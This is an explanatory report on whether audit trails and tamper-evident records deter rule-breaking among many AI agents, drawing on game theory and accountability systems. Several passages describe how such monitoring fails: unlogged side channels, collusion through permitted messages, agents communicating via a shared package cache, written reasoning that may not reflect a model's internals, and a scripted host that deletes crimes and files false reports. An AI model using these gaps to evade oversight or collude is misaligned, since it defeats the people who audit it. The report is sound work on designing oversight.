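# Transparency and Audit Trails Among Many Agents: Whether They Deter Rule-Breaking, and How to Test It

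## The question and the two-party case

An audit trail is an ordered record of who did what and when, which others can check later. Banks and hospitals have long kept audit trails of their staff's actions. Developers now keep them for AI agents, programs in which a large language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Many of these systems also have a shared state, meaning that all parties can see a single current version of the balances, files or permissions.

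Such records matter most where agents belong to different owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations deploy agents into a common environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no governing authority. When agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can address. An open record is attractive there because each party can check the others without controlling them.

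The hypothesis is that agents free to break the rules will still follow them if every breach is visible and the culprit loses more than it gains. With two parties, this is true under simple conditions. It is much less clear whether it remains true with tens or thousands of agents.

A software developer who signs as "Vario aka Mnehmos" states the hypothesis explicitly in a January 2026 blog post, *Trust Through Transparency*. Vario argues that trust comes from "freedom of agency, not constraint", and that parties cooperate when all actions are visible and they are free to act. Vario describes the principle as validated for two parties, in development for four, and a research question for N.

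The evidence is one playtest. Vario had built an engine for the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons that keeps characters, positions and injuries in a database. A single language model, Claude, played the game master and all four heroes in a fight against five goblins. Claude had a tool that could set a goblin's health directly to zero, and according to *The Consequence Manifesto*, a companion post, no authorisation layer prevented it from doing so. Claude instead used the dice for two rounds, in which one goblin died.

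This is a very weak test of the hypothesis, because one model played every side and so had nobody to cheat or fear. Vario stresses that no human was watching, which if anything is evidence against visibility as the cause of the good behaviour. Vario also describes no comparison run without the record. The post is useful as a clear statement of the claim.

### Prevention and deterrence

The playtest also mixed two ways of securing compliance: prevention, which blocks a breach before it takes effect, and deterrence, which lets the breach happen and punishes it afterwards. The engine used prevention when it rejected Claude's attempt to move a character through an obstacle. *Database-Driven Dungeon Mastering*, Vario's fuller account of the same session, says the AI "couldn't cheat even if it wanted to". But only deterrence, or Claude's own inclination, protected the goblins' health.

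Prevention works even on agents that are careless, impatient or about to leave, since it does not depend on what they expect to lose. But someone has to write the rule in a form that a program can check in advance, and control the gate through which every action passes. It is harder for an engine to test whether a bid is honest than whether a square on a grid is free. Deterrence can cover the dishonest bid if someone recognises it later, but only if the agent still has something to lose. Blockchains use both methods, although Vario offers them as proof that visibility is enough. The computers in the network refuse a transaction that spends coins the sender does not have, and some networks also confiscate the deposits of participants who misbehave.

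### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have a standard model of deterrence between two parties. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Here cooperating stands for keeping a rule and defecting for a breach. With one common choice of numbers, a player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
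| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If the two meet only once, both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

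In a repeated game, players consider future payoffs as well as current ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now. δ can also represent the probability that the game continues for another period, which is how experimenters usually implement it. Under this interpretation, play lasts 1/(1 − δ) periods on average.

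Suppose each player cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. If both are patient enough, neither wants to defect first, so cooperation in every period is an equilibrium.

The general result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Their proof covers every two-player game. For three or more players, they added a condition that ensures the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

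The theorem establishes that compliance is possible but does not guarantee it, because defection in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Compliance also fails if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

### When compliance pays

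A breach against a cooperating partner earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, once. Let p be the probability that the partner detects it. After detection both players defect, and the culprit earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 in every later period. Seen from today, that stream of losses is worth

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ).

The culprit suffers it with probability p, so compliance pays when

2 ≤ p × 2δ/(1 − δ).

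Dividing by 2 and multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 1 − δ ≤ pδ, which rearranges to

**δ ≥ 1/(1 + p).**

| Probability of detection, p | Smallest δ at which compliance pays | Average length of play at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 periods |

An agent that plans to breach in every period until someone detects it faces the same threshold. In the bare game p is always 1, since a victim who receives 0 knows what happened. Lower values of p describe breaches that take effect late or that the victim cannot tell from bad luck. The formula also leaves out false accusations, which would make compliance less attractive because an agent that kept the rules might lose the relationship anyway.

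With a one-off gain G and a loss L in each later period, the condition becomes δ ≥ G/(G + pL). If the probability of detection p falls to a tenth, making L ten times as large compensates for it. But when the players' only sanction is to stop cooperating, L cannot exceed 2, because a player who defects always earns at least 1 per period. A heavier penalty has to come from outside the game, for instance from a deposit that the culprit forfeits.

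People follow this logic only roughly, and they have to learn it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. For one set of payoffs, it estimated that 49, 55 and 62 per cent of subjects would cooperate in the opening round of their first repeated game at continuation probabilities of 0.105, 0.5 and 0.895 respectively. By the fifteenth game, the estimates were 20, 50 and 81 per cent. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium in that game when the continuation probability δ reaches 1/3, yet at 0.5 only an estimated half of experienced subjects cooperated.

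Language models also cooperate more when games are repeated. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play four social dilemmas against one another. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, saw the last three rounds and had a 0.8 probability of playing another round. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not tell us whether a model will recognise or choose it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, among models that could talk to each other and did not know when the game would end.

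Two experiments found different effects of patience on cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9, and it made no difference under repetition. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that cooperation rose with the discount factor for most models, in a game where one player gives up some of its payoff to benefit another. The ranges tested probably explain much of the difference. The payoffs in *CoopEval* put the threshold for sustaining cooperation at 0.5, below every value it tested, whereas *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested values from 0.1 to 0.99.

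Whether a complete record of actions restrains an agent also depends on how far ahead the agent reasons. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied agents that see every action and learn from it how their opponents play. Under certain assumptions, agents that also weigh the long-run effects of their choices end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Agents that only predict the opponent's next move and respond to it settle into an equilibrium of the game played once, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

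### From two players to many

The usual model for larger groups is the public goods game. Each of N players starts with an endowment e and puts an amount c into a common pool. The pool grows by a multiplier m, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and everyone receives an equal share. Player i therefore earns

e − cᵢ + (m/N)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N).

A player gets back only m/N of each unit contributed, where m is the multiplier and N is the number of players, so each player earns more by keeping the money, though the group earns most if everyone contributes. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player starts with 1 and the multiplier is 1.5. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5. If only one player keeps the money, that player ends with 2 and the others with 1 each. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 1.

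Group size has surprisingly little effect on the patience required for cooperation as long as everyone sees everything. In the three-player game, a free-rider gains 0.5 once and, if the others respond by ending all contributions, loses 0.5 in every later period, so the threshold at p = 1 is again 0.50. With the same multiplier and a thousand players, it rises only to 0.67. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) gives the general result that under perfect monitoring, with bounded gains and losses, the patience required does not depend on the number of players. Wolitzky adds that perfect monitoring is already a strong assumption for small groups and an extreme one for large groups.

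The two-party calculation assumes that the record is complete and true, that the culprit is obvious, that the victim does the punishing, and that nobody else can be bribed.

When there are only two parties, each can check the record against its own experience, because each took part in everything the record covers. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, and any one agent belongs to 999 of them, or 0.2 per cent. For what happened between the other pairs, the agent relies on whoever keeps the record, and on those pairs not having used a private channel. The amount of activity to monitor also grows with the group.

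In a two-player game, a player who kept the rules and still suffered a breach knows that the other player committed it. In a public goods game with N players who see only the total, an honest player who notices a missing contribution has N − 1 suspects. Wolitzky explains that theorems extending cooperation to imperfect public signals therefore typically require one player's breach to be statistically distinguishable from another's. A group that cannot identify the rule-breaker can still punish everyone, but then every accidental error brings punishment on the whole group. If each agent errs by accident in 1 per cent of periods, a pair avoids errors in 98 per cent of periods, but a group of a hundred does so in only 37 per cent.

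A victim in the prisoner's dilemma has its own reason to punish, since cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting earns 1. In a larger group, the harm to each player may be too small for anyone to bother punishing. With a thousand players and a multiplier of 1.5, one free-rider lowers each other player's payoff by 0.0015. Someone must then accept a loss to punish on behalf of the rest, and Fudenberg and Maskin observe that punishers must themselves face punishment if they fail to act. Reporting can also be risky. Wolitzky recounts that eBay sellers used to answer bad ratings from buyers with bad ratings of their own, which gave cheated buyers a reason to stay silent. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings.

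Adding a third party also makes bribery possible, since a culprit can share the proceeds of a breach with a witness, the record keeper or the enforcer.

Yet third parties also serve as witnesses, which a pair of agents in dispute lacks. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, studied games in which only some players see what a given player does and can announce it to the rest. They proved that very patient players can still sustain the full range of cooperative outcomes whenever at least two others observe each player. The group can punish both witnesses if their accounts differ, which deters lying unless the two have agreed on a false account. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, found that when players observe and talk to only their network neighbours, a folk theorem holds for any number of players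 if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any single player. A ring of agents meets this condition, but a hub with spokes does not, because all news of a breach has to travel through the hub.

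## Keeping a record that no single party can falsify

A central record keeper, like the hub in Benso's network, controls what the other agents learn about one another. A dishonest keeper could alter an entry, delete one or invent one. Signatures and hashes expose most of these frauds. A keeper that shows two different records to different readers is harder to catch, because each record can look flawless to those who see it.

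### Signatures and hash chains

An agent signs an entry by computing a signature from the entry and a private key that only the agent knows. Anyone can check the signature with the agent's matching public key. The record's keeper therefore cannot invent an entry in the agent's name, or change the amount in a real one, without the check failing.

A signature identifies only a key, so it does little to hold an agent accountable if the agent can change keys at will. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for holding computers in different organisations to account. It assumes that each key belongs to one lasting identity, since otherwise a culprit could return under a new name.

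Signatures also do not reveal that an entry is missing or out of order. For that, the keeper links the entries in a hash chain. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, the hash, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it. In PeerReview the formula is

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

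where H is the hash function, sₖ is the entry's sequence number, tₖ its type (such as "sent" or "received"), cₖ its content, and ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end.

A toy version shows what happens when someone alters an entry. Start from 500. For each payment, multiply the previous hash by 37, add 101 times the amount and keep the last three digits. The keeper then changes the second payment from 25 to 5:

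| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pays B 40 | 540 | 540 |
| 2. B pays C 25 (changed to 5) | 505 | 485 |
| 3. C pays A 10 | 695 | 955 |
| 4. A pays C 30 | 745 | 365 |

Every hash from the second entry onwards is different. An agent that wrote down only the original fourth hash, 745, can tell that something earlier has changed. But the toy function is easy to defeat. If the keeper also changes the third payment to 750, the third hash returns to 695 and the fourth to 745. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change for a real hash function such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs.

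The chain helps only if somebody else holds an earlier hash. A keeper with the only copy can change an entry, recompute everything after it and present a consistent chain. PeerReview therefore makes each computer, or node, hand out signed statements of its latest sequence number and hash. Every message carries one, and the recipient returns one of its own with the acknowledgement. If a node later cannot produce entries matching a hash it signed, the signed statement is proof against it. The statements also work as receipts, so a node cannot secretly leave out a message it exchanged with an honest partner.

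### Merkle trees

To prove with a hash chain that an old entry belongs to a record of a million, the keeper has to supply every later entry, or at least a hash of each. A Merkle tree reduces this to about twenty hashes. The keeper hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With seven entries the tree looks like this:

```
                root
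             /        \
         H1234         H567
         /   \         /   \
      H12     H34   H56     H7
      / \     / \   / \      |
     1   2   3   4 5   6     7
```

Here H1 and H2 are the hashes of entries 1 and 2, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on up the tree. To check that entry 4 is in the record, a reader who knows the root needs three hashes from the keeper: H3, H12 and H567. These three hashes are called an inclusion proof. The reader hashes entry 4 to get H4, combines it with H3 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H567. If the result equals the root, entry 4 is in the record.

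A consistency proof shows that a newer record only adds to an older one. Suppose a reader saved the root when the record had three entries. The keeper supplies H3, H4, H12 and H567. The reader can rebuild the old root from H12 and H3, and the new root from all four hashes. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an upper bound of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes per proof for a record of n entries, or 21 for a million.

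### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency uses such trees to monitor certificate authorities, the companies that issue the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. According to Cloudflare, which operates certificate logs, attackers hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011, forged a certificate for Google's domains and used it to impersonate Gmail.

An authority now submits each new certificate to public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a set delay. Major browsers reject certificates without these timestamps. Other organisations, called monitors, download every new entry and can warn a site's owner about a certificate the owner never requested.

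The system relies on detection, so a forged certificate works until somebody notices it and gets it revoked. Laurie and colleagues calculate that, if the log operates correctly, a certificate can be in use for at most twice the permitted delay before outsiders can inspect it. Chrome limits the permitted delay to 24 hours.

Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) stresses that a log's timestamp proves only that the operator promised to publish the certificate. An authority could collude with log operators who sign and then publish nothing. Chrome responded by requiring timestamps from two logs, or three for certificates valid for more than 180 days, which guarantees that a certificate becomes public if at least one of those logs is honest. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, proposes integrating the public log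 into the certificate.

The work of checking a log depends on the reader's role. A browser checks a few signatures however large the log is, and an inclusion proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. A monitor has to read every entry, so its work grows in proportion to their number. If every agent in a group monitored every other, the total reading would grow with the square of the group's size.

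### Different versions for different readers

A dishonest log operator can maintain two trees, showing the victim's browser one that contains the forged certificate and the site's owner one that omits it. Both trees only grow, and every inclusion and consistency proof is valid within its own tree. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

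The same trick works with any limited resource. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with ten units of storage could grant five to one client and eight to another, and keep a separate log for each. Each client sees a legitimate grant, and they can discover that the total is thirteen only by comparing their logs. When there are only two parties, the log's keeper has no second reader to show a different version to.

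The simplest remedy is for readers to compare the roots they have received. The operator signs each root it publishes, so two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that it cheated. If the numbers of entries differ, readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce for a record that has split. If half the readers have a false version, a reader who checks with ten others at random has only about one chance in a thousand of missing the discrepancy.

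But the readers need a way to contact one another that the operator does not control. Browsers have no obvious way to find each other, and a browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof reveals which site it is visiting. According to Educated Guesswork, internet engineers drafted a protocol for comparing roots and then abandoned it. Chrome instead checks a small sample of timestamps against Google's own records, so the protection depends on Google. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that Certificate Transparency still has no way to verify that an operator shows everyone the same log.

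Certificate Transparency has nevertheless exposed serious failures, some of which led browsers to stop trusting an authority. Educated Guesswork points out that many problems at authorities are simple mistakes that nobody is trying to hide, so publication is enough to reveal them. AI agents may also find it easier than browsers do to compare versions of a log. Apple's messaging app already does this with a similar log, which is more natural there because its users' devices exchange messages anyway.

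### Witnesses and Byzantine agreement

Readers can also delegate the comparison to a group of monitors. In the system Kong and colleagues propose, log operators send each new root to the monitors, who forward it to one another and wait for conflicting versions. If none arrives, they jointly sign the root. Browsers accept only roots signed by at least f + 1 monitors, where f is the largest number that may be dishonest. Any f + 1 signers include at least one honest monitor, which has already sent its version to the others. There must be at least 2f + 1 monitors so that the honest ones can produce f + 1 signatures on their own. The prototype ran with 32 monitors and tolerated 8 faulty ones.

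This design assumes that messages between honest monitors arrive within a known time. Without that assumption a missing reply may come from a dishonest party or a slow one, and the requirement is stricter. Computer scientists call a failure Byzantine if the failed party may do anything at all, including telling different lies to different parties. A protocol for Byzantine agreement lets the honest parties settle on one version despite such failures, provided that

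**n ≥ 3f + 1,**

where n is the number of parties and f the number that may be faulty.

The group cannot wait for more than n − f votes, because f parties might never answer. Two conflicting versions would each need n − f votes to be accepted, and any two sets of that size share at least n − 2f voters. If n − 2f is larger than f, at least one of those shared voters is honest and will not vote for both versions, so they cannot both be accepted.

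A group of 100 can therefore tolerate 33 faulty parties. Acceptance takes 67 votes, and any two sets of 67 share at least 34 voters. At most 33 of those can be faulty, so at least one is honest. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty parties, a group of four can tolerate one, and a group of two or three can tolerate none. In a simple protocol where everyone sends their vote to everyone else, each round takes 9,900 messages among 100 parties and 999,000 among 1,000.

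The bound applies to parties that fail independently. If one company runs 40 of 100 voting agents, that company alone can exceed the limit. A flaw shared by all copies of one language model could do the same without anyone intending it. So n is better understood as the number of independent operators than as the number of agents.

### PeerReview

In PeerReview, each node keeps its own log and a few other nodes serve as its witnesses, so the whole group does not have to agree on every entry. Nodes that receive signed hashes forward them to the sender's witnesses, which fetch the sender's log and check that all the hashes lie on a single chain. A node with two logs fails this check. The witnesses then feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the sender's software and compare the outputs with those in the log.

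Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually either has proof against a faulty node involved in the breach or permanently suspects one. Second, no one can produce a valid proof of misconduct against a correct node. Nodes come under suspicion when they stop answering and can clear themselves by responding.

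These guarantees require that messages between correct nodes eventually arrive, that nobody can forge signatures, and that every faulty node has at least one correct witness. One correct witness is enough, without a two-thirds majority, because it can show the proof to everyone else. But detection comes after the event, and Haeberlen and colleagues note that accountability alone is not enough where the damage is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money.

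The software must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Agents built on language models generally are not, so a witness that reruns one and gets a different answer has not proved misbehavior. Haeberlen and colleagues mention an alternative that suits agents better, in which auditors check the log against written rules. An auditor can then establish that an agent exceeded its spending limit, but not that it should have chosen a different supplier.

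The cost depends on how certain detection must be. Suppose that up to 10 per cent of nodes are faulty. To rule out a faulty node whose witnesses are all faulty too, each node needs as many witnesses as there could be faulty nodes. If the system assigns witnesses at random and accepts a one-in-a-million risk that some node has only faulty witnesses, far fewer are enough:

| Nodes | Witnesses per node, no risk | Witnesses per node, one-in-a-million risk |
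|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The numbers in the right-hand column grow slowly because each additional witness makes it ten times less likely that every witness is faulty. When detection is guaranteed, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes. For an email system on home broadband, Haeberlen and colleagues estimated a limit of about 130 nodes. If the system also accepts a one-in-a-million chance of missing any given breach, the number of messages grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and they estimated a limit of more than 10,000 nodes.

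Auditing also uses the witnesses' own capacity. In a test with file servers, assigning two witnesses to each server cut each server's throughput to about a third, because every server had to replay the work of two others. A selfish node might skip that work, and *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents a later protocol for systems with selfish nodes. The small numbers in the right-hand column also depend on witnesses being assigned at random, and do not hold if culprits can choose their own.

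### A cheating host in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared a central record with a shared one among AI agents. The researchers simulated a town in which ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, could work, talk and vote. The agents could also call four crime tools, which let them punch, intimidate or steal from others, or burn down their property. In the first three studies, which compared refusing crimes with punishing them, an honest engine kept the record. In Study 4, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations, A, B and C, and let C cheat.

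In two of the four conditions, C hosted the platform, ran the filter that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other two, each organisation ran its own node, and an action took effect only if both other organisations' nodes accepted it. Each condition had five runs of two simulated days each.

The researchers scripted the cheating rather than leaving it to the agents. The script let crimes by C's agents through, deleted those crimes from C's log, and, every four simulated hours, falsely reported an agent of A or B for intimidation.

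| Condition | Crimes committed | Genuine complaints proven | False reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | none to prove | none filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | none to prove | none filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | none to prove | 0 of 55 |

These outcomes followed largely from the design. An operator with the only log can delete from it, and C cannot cheat by voting on its own agents if nobody counts that vote. Hyland-Wood and colleagues list these results as checks on the experiment's validity, separate from their hypotheses. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol under test, and all three designed its system of rules, but they registered each study in advance and published the code and data.

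The script also left out some obvious attacks. Three organisations are too few for Byzantine agreement if one is dishonest. The shared record avoided this problem by requiring every other organisation to consent, but under that rule C could have paralysed A and B by refusing their legitimate actions. In the script, C never did this and no two organisations colluded. The agents also had no means of attacking the protocol itself. When the host was honest, the central log prevented crime as well as the shared record did.

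The design did not dictate how the agents would react, and both predictions about their reactions failed. The researchers expected the agents of A and B to report less once their complaints went nowhere, but they filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. They also did not attack C's agents more often than they did under the honest host, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents from the town. They may have kept reporting because the prompt told them in every condition that a reported crime would be proven from the record. One agent, whose profile told it to provoke conflict, committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against members of its own organisation.

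### What a true record leaves out

A record that nobody can falsify still covers only what is entered in it. In PeerReview, two faulty nodes can exchange messages without logging them, and no correct node will detect this as long as the faulty nodes' visible behaviour follows the protocol. A signed statement can also be false. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, an error that an auditor can discover only with data from elsewhere.

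A group can ensure that some actions are recorded by requiring an entry for every change to the shared state, as the simulated town did. Private conversation is harder to capture. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents made contact through a shared cache of software packages, which nobody had intended as a communication channel.

A record of actions also leaves out the reasoning behind them. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that calculate the same correct risk score for a heart patient, one of them through four errors that cancel out. The paper proposes that many independent auditors examine the reasoning and vote, under a scheme meant to give correct verdicts even if up to 30 per cent of participants are hostile. Auditors would still see only the reasoning that a model writes down, and the paper acknowledges that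 this may not match what happens inside the model.

Finally, an action can follow the rules and still defeat their purpose. Haeberlen and colleagues observe that if a storage network lets members choose how much space to contribute and accepts zero, no audit can find a member at fault for contributing nothing. Messages between agents raise the same problem. The filter in the simulated town could check which tool an agent used, with what inputs and how often, but not what a message meant to its reader. Agents could mislead one another, or agree to act against another agent, using only permitted messages with valid signatures.

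## How much must be observed as the number of agents grows

An open record deters only those breaches that somebody finds in it, and finding them takes work. Suppose that a group can afford one thorough audit per period, of an agent drawn at random. With N agents, each faces a probability p = 1/N of an audit. The two-party condition, δ ≥ 1/(1 + p), then becomes

**δ ≥ N/(N + 1).**

| Agents | Chance of an audit per period | Smallest δ at which compliance pays | Average length of play at that δ |
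|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 3 periods |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 11 periods |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 101 periods |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,001 periods |

With k audits per period the threshold is N/(N + k), so it depends only on the number of audits per agent. Ten audits among 10,000 agents deter as well as one among 1,000. A thousand periods is about 83 years for a supplier who trades once a month and about 17 minutes for a program that acts once a second, although the program must still give weight to its payoff at the end of that time.

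### One alarm for everybody

A hypothetical public light seems to avoid this arithmetic. It stays green if every agent complied in the last period and turns red if any did not, and the agents agree to stop cooperating once it turns red. Any breach is certain to turn the light red, so each agent faces p = 1 however many others there are. One bit of information per period would therefore be enough for a group of any size.

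This works only if nobody fails by accident. Suppose each agent that tries to comply still fails in 1 per cent of periods. One agent's breach then changes the light's colour only if all the others succeed, which has a probability of 0.004 per cent among a thousand agents. The light is red nearly all the time whatever any one agent does, so nobody has a reason to comply.

The example comes from *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), which studies how much information a large group needs when such accidents are possible. In the model, each agent's action leads to an individual outcome that depends partly on chance. Every outcome has at least some minimum probability whatever the agent does, and accidents are independent across agents. This is called player-level noise. The agents then see a public signal that depends only on the outcomes, such as a single light, a market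 price or a full list of every agent's outcome.

They measure the signal by its mutual information with the outcomes, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcomes that comes from seeing the signal. If X stands for the outcomes and Y for the signal,

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(y | x) / P(y)],

where the sum runs over all combinations of outcomes x and signals y. An accurate report of a fair coin toss carries one bit. A report that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits, and a report unrelated to the coin carries none. The channel capacity, C, is the largest mutual information that any pattern of behaviour by the agents could produce. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals, so a red or green light never provides more than one bit.

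### The limit on cooperation

Cooperation means that agents forgo gains they could make by breaking the rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any equilibrium the one-period gain that agents forgo, averaged over agents and over time, is at most

κ × u × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ),

where u is the range of an agent's payoffs and κ is a constant that depends only on the amount of noise. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, this bound is close to zero. The agents then do roughly what suits each of them best in the current period, as if they would never meet again.

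The proof has two main steps. First, an agent's action affects the signal only through that agent's own outcome, so it can have a large effect only if the signal carries a lot of information about that outcome. Second, because the noise is independent, the information about individual outcomes cannot add up to more than C. On average, then, the signal contains at most C/N of information about each agent's outcome, which limits how far the others can reward or punish that agent for its action.

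If C stays fixed while the number of agents grows a hundredfold, the bound falls to a tenth. To keep the bound constant at a given δ, the information must grow in proportion to N. The table of single audits fits this result. Auditing one agent with two possible actions yields at most one bit. At the thresholds in the table, (1 − δ)N is close to 1, so each group is about as patient as the limit requires.

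Random auditing is almost the best use of limited information. Suppose each agent's outcome becomes public with the same small probability in every period, independently of the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for this case, showing that the group can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes if (1 − δ)N log N/C goes to zero. This condition differs from the one in the impossibility result only by the factor log N, which is 6.9 for a thousand agents and 13.8 for a million. Both theorems describe how the requirements grow but don't give an exact threshold for a particular group.

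The strategies behind the folk theorem divide time into long blocks. Each agent accumulates a score that depends only on audits of its own actions, and the scores determine how well each agent does in the next block. Over a long block, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. But occasionally one agent's score gets so high or low that no further reward or punishment is possible, and then the whole group has to change its behaviour. The factor log N arises because this is more likely to happen to at least one agent when there are more of them.

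Whether C grows as fast as N depends on what the group watches. A market price, the total catch from a fishery or the output of a team has roughly the same capacity however many people contribute to it. Each rating on eBay or Airbnb concerns one participant, so the capacity of the ratings grows with the number of participants. The capacity of an audit trail with an entry for every action also grows, but if the group can check only a fixed number of entries, the trail's effective capacity is fixed. Appointing a central overseer does not help by itself, because the impossibility theorem also holds when only a mediator sees the signal and advises the agents privately.

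The theorem leaves room for cooperation partly because it limits only the average temptation across agents, so a few agents may still forgo large gains. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, only the seller can cheat, and it can cheat many buyers. One bit of information per period about the seller's conduct is then enough to sustain cooperation, however many buyers there are. A group can therefore save effort by watching the agents that could gain from cheating.

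Second, the theorem assumes that accidents are independent. If agents interact in groups of K whose members' accidents may be related, KC replaces C. If the accidents of all N agents may be related, the bound no longer depends on N. Agents that run on the same language model may make the same mistake at the same time, so the bound is less informative for them, though this does not establish that they can cooperate.

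### An earlier theorem based on privacy

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion from differential privacy. Computer scientists developed this standard for publishing statistics without exposing any individual. A published signal satisfies it with parameters ε and γ if, whenever one person changes their data, the probability of any event E changes only within the limits

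P(E) ≤ e^ε × P′(E) + γ,

where P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the change, in either order. Small values of ε and γ mean that the signal reveals little about any one person. That protects privacy, but it also protects rule-breakers, since the others cannot react to a breach that barely affects what they see.

With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Pai and colleagues show that in equilibrium no agent ever forgoes a one-period gain larger than

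(δ/(1 − δ)) × (ε + γ).

Publishing the actions of k randomly chosen agents out of N gives ε = 0 and γ = k/N. With one audit among 1,000 agents, the largest gain that agents will forgo is 0.009 at δ = 0.9 and 0.099 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.999 it is 0.999, which is no restriction.

This bound covers every agent in every period, whereas the newer one covers only averages. But the newer theorem rules out more when the signal is a single noisy total. For such a signal, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that arguments like the earlier ones exclude cooperation only if the average length of play is well below √N periods, while their theorem excludes it if the average is well below N. For a million agents, these thresholds are a thousand and a million periods.

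Poor monitoring also hinders harmful cooperation. Pai and colleagues apply their theorem to an industry in which many firms see only the market price, which also moves with random shifts in demand. No firm can tell whether another has exceeded its agreed output, so the firms cannot sustain a cartel. A more informative record could help colluding agents police one another, as well as help the group police them.

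### Punishing everyone

When a group cannot tell who broke a rule, it can threaten to punish all its members, but this creates two problems. The first arises even without accidents, and *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) made it famous. In the paper, a team's members choose how hard to work, but nobody can see individual effort, so the team can base pay only on its total output.

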